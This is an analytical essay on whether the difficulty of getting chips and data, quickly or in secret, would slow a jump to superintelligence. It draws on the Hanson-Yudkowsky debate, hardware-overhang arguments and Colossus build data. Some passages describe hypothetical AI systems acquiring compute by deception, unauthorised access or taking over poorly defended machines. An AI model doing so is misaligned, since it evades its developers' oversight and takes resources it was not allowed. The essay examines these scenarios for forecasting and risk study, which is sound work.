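# Whether the need for hardware and data, and the difficulty of getting them in secret, would slow a jump to superintelligence

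## The hardware argument and the terms it uses

Takeoff speed is how fast artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the reasoning behind a very fast takeoff in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as sorting takeoffs into slow (decades to centuries), moderate (months to years) and fast (minutes to days).

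The hardware argument is an objection to the fast end of that range. Its defenders hold that a jump to superintelligence would be slow or visible, because nobody could get the chips and data for it quickly or in secret. AI researchers use "compute" to mean the amount of calculation a project has or uses, and loosely the chips that supply it. A well-known debate in 2008 was about a related question, whether a small project could overtake the rest of the world.

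The programmer John Carmack, known for the video game *Doom*, gave a short version of the hardware argument in an August 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He expected the first human-level system to need thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the specialised chips used to train and run AI). He said that nobody can rent that many at short notice, and that the data centres that house them take years to build. He had heard of engineers who spent a month rewiring a network because the first wiring was wrong. The finished system would also be suited to a particular chip and a particular set of connections between chips, so it could not simply be moved to other machines. Carmack allowed that the program itself might fit on a thumb drive, but a thief who took it would still have to build the data centre.

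Gavin Uberti, of a chip start-up, argued in an interview released by the podcast publisher Colossus (2023) that each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models had taken exponentially more compute, so superintelligence would have to wait for a data centre far bigger than any on Earth. He expected GPT-5 to take two years, and GPT-6 and its new data centres to take another three to five. GPT-6 came sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and, as AFP reported, began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. But a version number is a commercial label, not a measure of compute, so the error counts against Uberti's timetable more than against his reasoning.

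### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument has four premises. "The project" here is whoever attempts the jump.

1. A jump to superintelligence needs far more compute than the project has when its AI reaches human level.
2. The project cannot get more hardware quickly.
3. The project cannot get more hardware secretly.
4. The same holds for data: the jump needs more than the project has, and the project can get more neither quickly nor secretly.

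If all four hold, the jump is slow, visible or both.

The argument depends most on premise 1. If the project already has enough compute when its AI reaches human level, the difficulty of buying more doesn't matter. Writers on takeoff call one version of this case a hardware overhang, meaning that so many chips already exist that developers could scale up a new method at once without building more. If premise 1 is true, slow supply makes the jump slow even if the project hides every chip, and a failure of secrecy makes it visible even if the chips arrive within weeks. A critic who accepts premise 1 therefore has to refute both the premise about speed and the premise about secrecy. The need for data supports the argument separately, because a project with all the chips it wanted could still run short of training data.

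Disputes about AI risk tend to come from disagreement over causal claims like this one. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the podcast on which Carmack spoke. They paired optimists with pessimists on existential risk and looked for the root of each disagreement. About two thirds of the roots were claims about causes or forecasts, and only 19% were claims about present facts. The hardware argument fits this pattern, because Carmack's critics can accept that data centres take years to build and still deny that the jump would need a new one.

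"Not quickly" means different lengths of time for different kinds of hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives three delays. Training a leading new model takes about three months, bringing a new chip technology into factories and printing a stock of the chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. Data centres fall in between. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives typical waits of one to two years for a large cluster and one to three years for a very large data centre.

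Human-level AI might shorten these delays by doing the engineering itself. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues against relying on this, because chip plants and power stations have long lead times and depend on scarce natural resources, which have long lead times of their own. Even so, the paper's estimates leave room for a very large supply eventually, with the output of wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) growing by 85% a year for fifteen years, a ten-thousandfold increase.

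### Counting compute

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. In a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson mentions a training run of 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as already done, and gives 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP as his median guess for training human-level AI with the methods of 2020. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. For example, a thousand chips, each half as powerful as an H100, make 500 H100e.

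Developers use compute for training, inference and experiments. Training compute is the calculation that produces a model. Inference compute runs the trained model, for customers or for the developer's own staff. Experiment compute tests research ideas before a main training run. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks the need for experiment compute among the strongest objections to the idea that software alone could produce rapid progress.

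Progress in AI depends on better methods as well as more chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a given level of ability needs, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a project doubles its chips and also finds methods that reach the same level of ability with a third of the compute, its effective compute becomes six times as large (2 × 3).

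*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. These multiply to 11.25, which the report rounds down to a combined growth of tenfold a year, with wide uncertainty on each factor.

These rates show how much the argument depends on premise 1. An illustrative scenario in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) assumes that superintelligence requires a hundred times as much compute as human-level AI, and that available compute grows at a rate of 0.25 a year. With no spare capacity at the start, a hundredfold rise at that rate takes ln(100)/0.25 years, or about eighteen. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, it takes two years. Growth in hardware and spending alone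 would take about three and a half years, and better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips, would take a little over four.

So if the DeepMind rates are right and the gap is a hundredfold, the jump should take a few years without any new chips, even at the pace of human researchers. Whether AI systems could do this research much faster is the question behind models of a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI methods while the stock of chips stays fixed. But the multiplication treats efficiency gains as independent of hardware, when researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which use chips.

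### Slower, and noticed earlier

People who use the hardware argument often treat two effects as one. A shortage of chips may slow the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence. A large purchase of chips may also reveal the project to outsiders sooner after it starts.

Slowing a jump does not necessarily give outsiders more time to respond. Suppose a jump takes twelve months and outsiders discover it in month ten, which leaves them two months to act. If a chip shortage stretches the jump to twenty-four months and they discover it in month twenty-two, they still have two months. If an unusual chip order had instead exposed the original project in its first month, they would have had eleven months without any slowing. Slowing a jump that stays secret still has some value, since rival projects may catch up in the meantime, but nobody can respond to a project they do not know about.

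In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) builds this distinction into a model of two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI. Catch-up time is how long the lagging country needs to reach the other's frozen level if it secretly resumes work. The response window is the time the other country has to act on the secret advance. In the worked example, the lagging country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.74 months to close the same gap, because Gan assumes that the stock of chips doubles every six months throughout. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates for real countries. The mechanism is still a problem for the hardware argument, because chips that a country installs openly while honouring a pause shorten the warning its rival would get later.

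### Three kinds of secret buyer

The difficulty of premise 3 depends heavily on who is hiding.

A company can buy chips lawfully and has little need to conceal the purchase, but it can conceal what the chips are doing. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected AI companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Of the 20 with a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. One common reason for expecting companies to keep them internal was that chips used to serve customers are unavailable for research.

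That trade-off also gives a company a quick source of hardware. In Gan's model, a leading developer puts 50% of its compute into making models more capable and 5% into safety research, which leaves 45% for customers. If it stopped serving customers, it could nearly double its capability research compute, from 50% to 95% of the total, without new chips or a building permit. Research would be only about 1.4 times as fast, because Gan assumes that its pace grows with the square root of research compute. Customers would notice the missing service, even if they could not tell why.

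A state can run a covert project, one whose hardware or existence it hides from other governments or from the public. It has money, land and secrecy laws, but other states look for large sites and may restrict chip sales to it, in which case it has to smuggle chips or make its own. They may also demand inspections. Under Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, each side would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. The question for a state is therefore how many chips it could hide and how far it could get with them. Hiding a few thousand would refute an unqualified version of premise 3 but might not affect the jump.

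An AI system acting for itself, without its developer's approval, would have the most difficulty obtaining hardware because it owns none. It would have to get a great deal of compute in one place, by deception or unauthorised access. Carmack's point about connections between chips applies most strongly here. He said the same calculation might run at a thousandth of the speed if it were spread over a million mobile phones instead of a thousand GPUs in a warehouse. But the system may not need more hardware. Silverton Consulting's *FAST(HARD) or Slow(soft)AGI takeoff*, a consultant's blog post that answers Carmack, raises the possibility that the system improves its own algorithms within the hardware it already occupies, which may be its developer's entire cluster.

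### The main replies

The blog post's suggestion is one of a family of replies based on the idea that better algorithms can replace chips. These replies attack premise 1, the claim that the jump needs far more compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a strong version, in which software progress alone could plausibly bring faster and faster advances with hardware held constant. Davidson's best guess that superintelligence would follow human-level AI in less than a year rests on similar grounds. Human-level AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and algorithmic efficiency was already doubling about once a year without it.

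Another objection to premise 1 is that the chips used to train a model can then run many copies of it as a workforce. Carmack himself guessed that thousands of GPUs might run a "clan" of about 128 human-level systems at once. Silverton Consulting says running one system takes a hundredth to a thousandth of the hardware needed to train it. Both figures are estimates. Silverton Consulting also acknowledges that a hundred people are not a superintelligence, but adds that a hundred people wholly devoted to one task might come close on that task.

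Data can be generated or copied, which weakens premise 4. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage of high-quality data fairly smoothly by training systems on their own interactions, in simulation and in the real world. Developers could also copy another developer's data or train on its model's answers, which counts more directly against the claims about speed and secrecy. The forum post *Limiting factors to predict AI take-off speed* takes the opposite view for most of science, arguing that even an infinitely intelligent AI would have to wait for measurements of the physical world. It makes exceptions for mathematics and for AI development, where most of the progress can happen inside computers. Premise 4 is therefore weakest for AI development, the field that would drive the jump.

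## The 2008 debate over a small project that overtakes the world

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued, in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, over whether one small project could improve its AI so quickly that it passed everyone else. They nicknamed such a jump "foom". They debated again in person in June 2011, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

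Hanson doubted that one project could gather enough knowledge, and Yudkowsky assumed that hardware would be plentiful. Neither based his case on a shortage of chips. Yudkowsky's assumption matters more here because it contradicts premise 1 of the hardware argument and, in one of his scenarios, premise 2.

### Hanson's case: too many small insights

Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor looking at a plan from UberTool, a made-up company that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. UberTool intends to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson accepted that tools sometimes improve one another in a rapid burst, but he wrote that such bursts usually run out quickly, and that at most three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

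Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying UberTool's plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of their time. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do better.

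He also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The lead grows when success depends on a few crucial choices and when one win helps to secure the next. It shrinks when information leaks and when competitors share standards or need inputs from each other. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and the advantage of earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would gain more from earlier wins than human teams do.

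Hanson did expect the world to change fast at some point. *Emulations Go Foom*, his post of 22 November 2008, described the takeoff he thought most likely, which begins with emulations, or software copies of human brains. He later estimated that the next great economic transition would take roughly a decade, an estimate that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes. But in his summary of the 2011 debate, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he called it quite unlikely that one team could find an innovation that took it from "tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks".

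Hanson's argument covers only projects that start with "tiny" resources. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), the small team again starts with resources that are tiny on a global scale. A company that already owns a sizeable share of the world's AI chips starts with much more, and it may also employ a good part of the community whose small insights Hanson thought necessary.

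### Yudkowsky's case: recursion and spare hardware

Yudkowsky gave his reasons most fully in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). One was recursion. If a fixed group of people improves a machine at a steady rate *m*, its ability *y* rises in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the machine does the improving, the rate is proportional to its current ability, so d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and ability grows exponentially. Real progress would not follow this equation exactly. Yudkowsky expected it either to stall, because each improvement yielded too little to make the next one possible, or to explode. He thought a gentle rise would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

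One commenter answered that *m* can take any value. In the simple equation, ability doubles every ln(2)/*m* years, so a doubling takes about fourteen years if *m* is 0.05 a year and five days if *m* is 50. Nothing in the equation marks where slow growth becomes fast. Replying to a similar complaint, Yudkowsky said that human timescales occupy a narrow band among all possible speeds, so an AI would probably be either slower or faster than that. That argument is persuasive only if the starting speed could be anything. Another commenter, Phil, pointed out that people will do all the early work of improving the AI, and that even afterwards it will depend on the human economy for parts. Both facts tie the early pace to the human one, and the second is a version of the hardware argument.

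His other main reason was what he called a resource bonanza. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that the changes it plans would take fifty years. It then gets far more computing power, by taking over poorly defended machines or by legal means such as renting. Yudkowsky supposed that 10,000 times the computing power might make it only ten times as fast at improving itself, in which case the fifty years of work would still take five. For the work to take only weeks, the gains would have to compound. He argued that they would, because every later improvement to the program would run on 10,000 times as much hardware. He compared this to a pile of uranium, which can start a chain reaction when someone adds more of the same material.

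The scenario also depends on the AI starting small. Yudkowsky contrasted human evolution, in which brains grew about fivefold in five million years, with an AI that expands onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. An AI running on a thousand processors could in principle expand that much, but one that already fills a cluster of 100,000 AI chips would need 500 million, far more than exist.

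He added that people were wasting much of the hardware they already had. A processor of the time ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so he suspected that a midsize cluster with the right program could think much faster than a person. In his view, the intelligence explosion itself would begin once an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers.

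Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) turned the first of these reasons into an economic question about how much extra thinking an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. If each round of improvement yields more thinking than went into it, growth sustains itself. He looked for evidence in the history of human evolution, and his outline of the paper, *New report*, lists the difficulties with this. The curves of difficulty for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers are almost certainly different. People can only observe a planet where intelligence did evolve, so the fact that it evolved on Earth is poor evidence that it was easy. The paper also takes up Hanson's question of whether the explosion would happen in one project or across the whole economy. The outline describes the minimal conditions for starting an explosion as a great open uncertainty, which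 is much more cautious than the 2008 posts.

### Hardware overhang

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate, and the researcher Anders Sandberg examined the role of idle hardware in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). They considered what would happen if software, rather than hardware, were the last obstacle to human-level AI. Chips would keep improving while researchers searched for the method, creating a hardware overhang. When researchers found the method, the chips would be much better than one human-level AI needs, so the developer could immediately run many copies, or faster or larger versions.

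Suppose, for example, that a project can afford just enough hardware to run one human-level AI but lacks the method, and that the hardware it can afford doubles in speed every two years. If it gets the method now, it can run one copy, but if it gets the method in twenty years, it can run 1,024. On this view, people who are optimistic about software should expect human-level AI early, followed by growth at about the pace of hardware improvement, while pessimists should expect it late, followed by a very sharp jump.

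Bostrom used the same idea in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*. He described the speed of a takeoff as the effort put into improving the system (optimisation power) divided by how hard the system is to improve (recalcitrance). An overhang makes recalcitrance low for a while, because putting a finished program on chips already in data centres is much easier than inventing a better program or building a factory.

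If the shortage was in ideas rather than chips, decades of production have already supplied the hardware, and the jump would be faster as a result. But the project would still need access to those chips. Most of the world's AI chips are already being used by their owners, so a small team would have to rent them, which takes money and leaves a record, or seize them.

### One human lifetime of computing

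Because the human brain is the only known system with human-level ability, writers on both sides use it to guess how much hardware the right method would need. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He took estimates from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s most seriously, and thought there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is needed.

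Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so a brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s does about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by the age of thirty. An H100-class chip also runs at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, so a thousand of them would do the same amount of computation in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The table compares these estimates with thirty years of brain computation at the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's range.

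| Brain, FLOP/s | Lifetime, FLOP | Time on 1,000 chips | GPT-4, in lifetimes | Grok 4, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | about 3 hours | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | about 12 days | 20 | 500 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | about 3 years | 0.2 | 5 |

On the middle row, a developer with a learning method as good as the brain's could train a human-level system in under two weeks on a cluster small enough to escape notice. Training Grok 4 took more compute than a human lifetime on every row. So unless the brain needs far more compute than Carlsmith's range allows, the largest developers passed the brain's lifetime total some time ago but still lack a learning method as good as the brain's.

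The comparison doesn't show how hard that method is to find. A lifetime figure counts one successful run, but not the experiments a developer would have to do first or the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced a brain able to learn so well from so little data. A chip's speed rating also leaves out how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory, which often limits how much of that speed a program can use.

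People also disagree about how far a machine could improve on the brain. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*) note that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, and a person about as much as a large light bulb. They infer that AI could become much more efficient. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* is by a critic who thinks the brain is already close to efficient, and who takes foom to mean going from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's in days or hours. If he is right about the brain, a much more capable system needs much more hardware, which is premise 1. But the comparison with a light bulb shows only that AI could become as efficient as the brain, and even if the brain is efficient, a machine could still run faster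 or in many copies.

### What bigger training runs settled

Grok 4 took about 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about two years earlier. Nobody in the 2008 debate planned for growth like this. The leading systems came from companies that spent billions of dollars on ever larger clusters, and each system was somewhat better than the one before. This is evidence against the picture of a small team with a thousand processors, at least as an account of how AI would reach its present level. It fits Hanson's picture better, since thousands of researchers contributed small improvements and many of them published their work.

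Hanson was right that knowledge would matter more than clever design, which is some support for premise 4, but wrong that people would have to enter it by hand. In a 2008 post he praised Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, arguing that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. Readers of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, have brought up that post again. Later language models instead got their knowledge by training on enormous amounts of text.

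Robin Hanson expected brain emulations to come first, but machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The researcher Paul Christiano later took up the case for a gradual takeoff, though even he gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast one.

Developers found that more compute made their methods work better, but that is not evidence that every method needs such large training runs. Training runs also grew during a period when people did most of the research. Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens once AI can do AI theory as well as people can, so a steady rise up to that point fits both his view and Hanson's.

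### A method that needs no data centre

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks a small project is still the most likely route to superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that large language models will never get there, and that someone will eventually find a different method closer to how the brain learns. He thinks the cortex, the outer layer of the human brain, runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout, and that its design must be fairly simple because it has to fit in a small genome. Humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design.

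Byrnes guesses that such a method could train a human-level system from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using on language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Spread over a thirty-year lifetime, that is 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Ten H100s would supply that total in a little over three weeks. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten, and a full training run to take perhaps a couple of weeks.

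Byrnes expects the rest of the jump to need just as few resources. He thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, superintelligence will take between zero and thirty more person-years of research, and no more than two calendar years. He says the scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of research between the same two points. In his view, tens of thousands of groups could afford the hardware, so watching the giant data centres would help governments only a little. The method would not need a library of human text either. Byrnes points to children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and made one for themselves, which a language model trained on no grammatical text would not do. If he is right, all four premises of the hardware argument are false.

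Byrnes argues that such a method could remain undiscovered despite the money at stake, because simple ideas sometimes arrive very late. Nobody put wheels on suitcases for a long time, and the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, remains unsolved after years with a million-dollar prize on it. These examples show only that such a delay is possible, and Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in technologies with extreme profit potential are rare. His compute figure depends on his own views about which calculations the brain performs, which he does not defend in the essay.

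A critic who replied beneath it grants that a new method may come, but expects an early, inefficient version first. That version might need a thousand times as much compute as the brain, and it would be useful in combination with language models. The critic therefore expects somebody with a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The critic also thinks a program like DeepMind's AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much compute to play Go at a strongly superhuman level as to play at the level of a skilled human.

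Byrnes replies that a slow takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the method do impressive work yet blocks superintelligence for hundreds of person-years, and he cannot see what it would be. The critic suggests the slow work of making the algorithm as efficient as the brain. That seems the better guess, because large language models also have a simple core, which the critic thinks would fit in a thirty-page guide, and they still took years of improvement. But it gives the hardware argument only limited support. Needing 300 times as much computing power would stop a team with ten chips, but a developer that already has 100,000 could go from a run on a few hundred chips to one on its whole cluster without buying anything. The critic allows that scaling up could be fairly quick if the data centres built for language models are still standing.

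For this reason, some people concerned about AI risk once wanted to advance AI as fast as possible, so that the smartest systems would always need most of the world's hardware and no surplus could build up. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea in their supplement, and mention that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used it in 2023 to justify moving quickly before he set about building far more hardware. They reply that an AI using a large share of the world's computing power might be clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, and then a thousand faster systems could follow. Only the chip designs would have to wait for factories. They also object that the chips used for training can afterwards run many copies of the finished system.

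## Colossus and how fast a frontier cluster can be built

The two computing clusters that Elon Musk's company xAI built around Memphis, Tennessee, are the best available test of premise 2, the claim that a project cannot get more hardware quickly. xAI had a lot of money and was in a hurry. Its first cluster, Colossus, began training models in 2024, and work on a much larger one, Colossus 2, started in 2025. Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and now owns both.

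### How xAI built them

xAI and Nvidia put together the first 100,000 chips of Colossus in 122 days, and training began 19 days after the first rack of equipment arrived, according to NVIDIA (2024), which gives many months to years as the usual time for a system of that size. xAI saved time by moving into an empty appliance factory, so it had no shell to put up, and by buying a chip that Nvidia was already selling in volume. The 122 days are therefore the time it took to fit out an existing building. They leave out the time that chip factories spent making the processors.

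Connecting Colossus to the electricity grid took longest. xAI started on gas turbines, and Teslarati, a news site that covers Musk's companies, reported that a 150-megawatt (MW) substation was ready only in early 2025, months after training had begun. A second was due that autumn, about a year after the chips started running. US grid operators take more than 55 months to process a request for over 200 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. The turbines let xAI avoid that queue, but it drew criticism for their nitrogen oxide emissions. By March 2025 Colossus had 200,000 H100 and H200 chips (the H200 is an H100 with more memory) and needed about 300 MW.

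Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI hardware, gives dates for each stage at both sites.

| Date | Cluster | Capacity, H100e | Months since work began |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus | 100,000 | about 4 |
| February 2025 | Colossus | 200,000 | 9 to 10 |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 280,000 | about 8 |
| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 560,000 | about 13 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 | about 16 |

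SpaceX gives a much shorter time for Colossus 2, telling investors that it brought the cluster online in 91 days, against about two years for an ordinary 100 MW site on empty land (Friedman 2026, *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*). By Epoch's dates, about eight months passed between the start of work and the first working chips, so SpaceX presumably starts counting later.

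Epoch AI had also expected faster progress. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would reach one gigawatt (GW, a thousand MW) of total power in February 2026, twelve months after the start. But in April the site still had only half the computing capacity it would have in July, so it probably passed a gigawatt a few months late. That was still quick compared with other large American sites in the same survey, where the time from first construction to a gigawatt ranged from one to 3.6 years.

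xAI again supplied its own electricity. It put the turbines over the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch's notes on the site, which 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes. Electrek later counted nearly 50 turbines there. The buildings then became the slow part. On 15 June 2026 Epoch AI found the third building's roof half finished. Epoch normally allows about 150 days from a finished roof to working chips, which covers fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. That building could therefore add nothing before late autumn.

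In September 2026 Colossus 2 could supply about 946 MW to its computers, more than any other AI site. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which the AI developer Anthropic uses, had passed it with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 still had the most computing capacity.

Renting can be faster than building. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a cluster from SpaceX, although Carmack had thought that nobody could rent thousands of GPUs at short notice. Bavto (2026) says that the deal gives Anthropic sole use of the original Colossus, by then more than 220,000 chips, for $1.25 billion a month. According to the part of SpaceX's filing that Willison (2026) reproduces, the capacity builds up over May and June. So Anthropic got twice as many chips in about two months as xAI had installed in four. This was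 possible only because another company had already built the cluster and was willing to stop using it, and Friedman takes the price as a sign of how scarce such capacity is. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could get the chips back sooner than it could build a second Colossus.

On these figures, premise 2 holds for a jump that takes days or weeks, because even xAI needed four months to build Colossus in an existing building. It fails if the jump takes a year or more, because a well-funded company can add a cluster of a million H100e in that time, as long as someone is making the chips.

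### From chips to days

Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. To do that much computation in 100 days (8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds), a cluster must sustain about 5.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s.

Chips do not reach their rated speed throughout a training run. Epoch's article on decentralised training assumes 30% of the rated speed, while Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, assume 40%. The rating itself depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. An H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> with 8-bit numbers. To Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers (*Methodology*).

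At 8-bit precision and 30% utilization, each H100 contributes about 5.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, so the run needs about 97,000 chips to reach 5.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, which comes to about 124 MW for this run and about 130 MW for 100,000 chips. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%.

| Number format | Share of rated speed | H100s needed | Power before cooling |
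|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 40% | 73,000 | 93 MW |
| 8-bit | 30% | 97,000 | 124 MW |
| 16-bit | 40% | 146,000 | 186 MW |
| 16-bit | 30% | 195,000 | 249 MW |

Based on the 8-bit, 30% row, the first 100,000 chips of Colossus could have done Grok 4's run in a little over three months. Colossus 2 could do it in about nine days if it did nothing else, though its owner divides the site between several users and many jobs. A run ten times as large would take Colossus 2 about three months, and one a hundred times as large would take nearly two and a half years.

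Premise 2 therefore depends on the size of the gap in premise 1. If superintelligence needs ten times Grok 4's training compute, the owner of Colossus 2 already has enough chips. If it needs a hundred times as much, the owner must wait years or find about nine more clusters that size to finish in a hundred days.

### Where the chips come from

A company that wants nine more such clusters depends on a handful of suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) maps this supply chain to judge whether governments could police it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. It also does advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, at a scale no other company matches. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, a fast type called high-bandwidth memory. TSMC and the memory makers print their finest patterns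 with extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds.

A finished AI chip needs all of these steps, so a shortage at any one limits the whole supply. A buyer with unlimited money can outbid others for the existing output, but increasing output requires more machines and factory space, which Forethought estimates take many months to years to add. Delivery adds less time. Epoch assumes that a chip goes into service about one quarter after it is sold.

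World output is nevertheless large compared with any single cluster. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's stock of AI chips passed 15 million H100e in January 2026. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's sales data, reports the growth rate in its title. At that rate, another 15 million would arrive by August, or a little over two million a month. Colossus 2 holds about two weeks of that output, and nine more clusters like it would take the world's entire output for four to five months.

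The chip supply chain would hardly slow a project that needs one more cluster, but it would slow one that needs ten more, and other chip customers would notice. A government could order its companies to give up their chips, but a company would have to compete for them in the market. The supply chain also makes it hard to produce chips in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complicated. Smuggling moves existing chips to new owners but doesn't add to the total.

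### How fast the largest sites are growing

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, about as fast as the world's total capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months. Power has grown more slowly because newer chips do more calculation per watt. Capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year and power about 2.3 times, so capacity per watt must have grown by about 43% a year. Berg and Ho, working separately on a different question, assumed annual growth of 40%.

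If the seven-month doubling continued, the largest site would grow a hundredfold in just under four years. Genewein and colleagues' rates for hardware and spending imply a similar time, three and a half years. Both estimates are evidence against a jump that depends on new hardware and takes less than a year.

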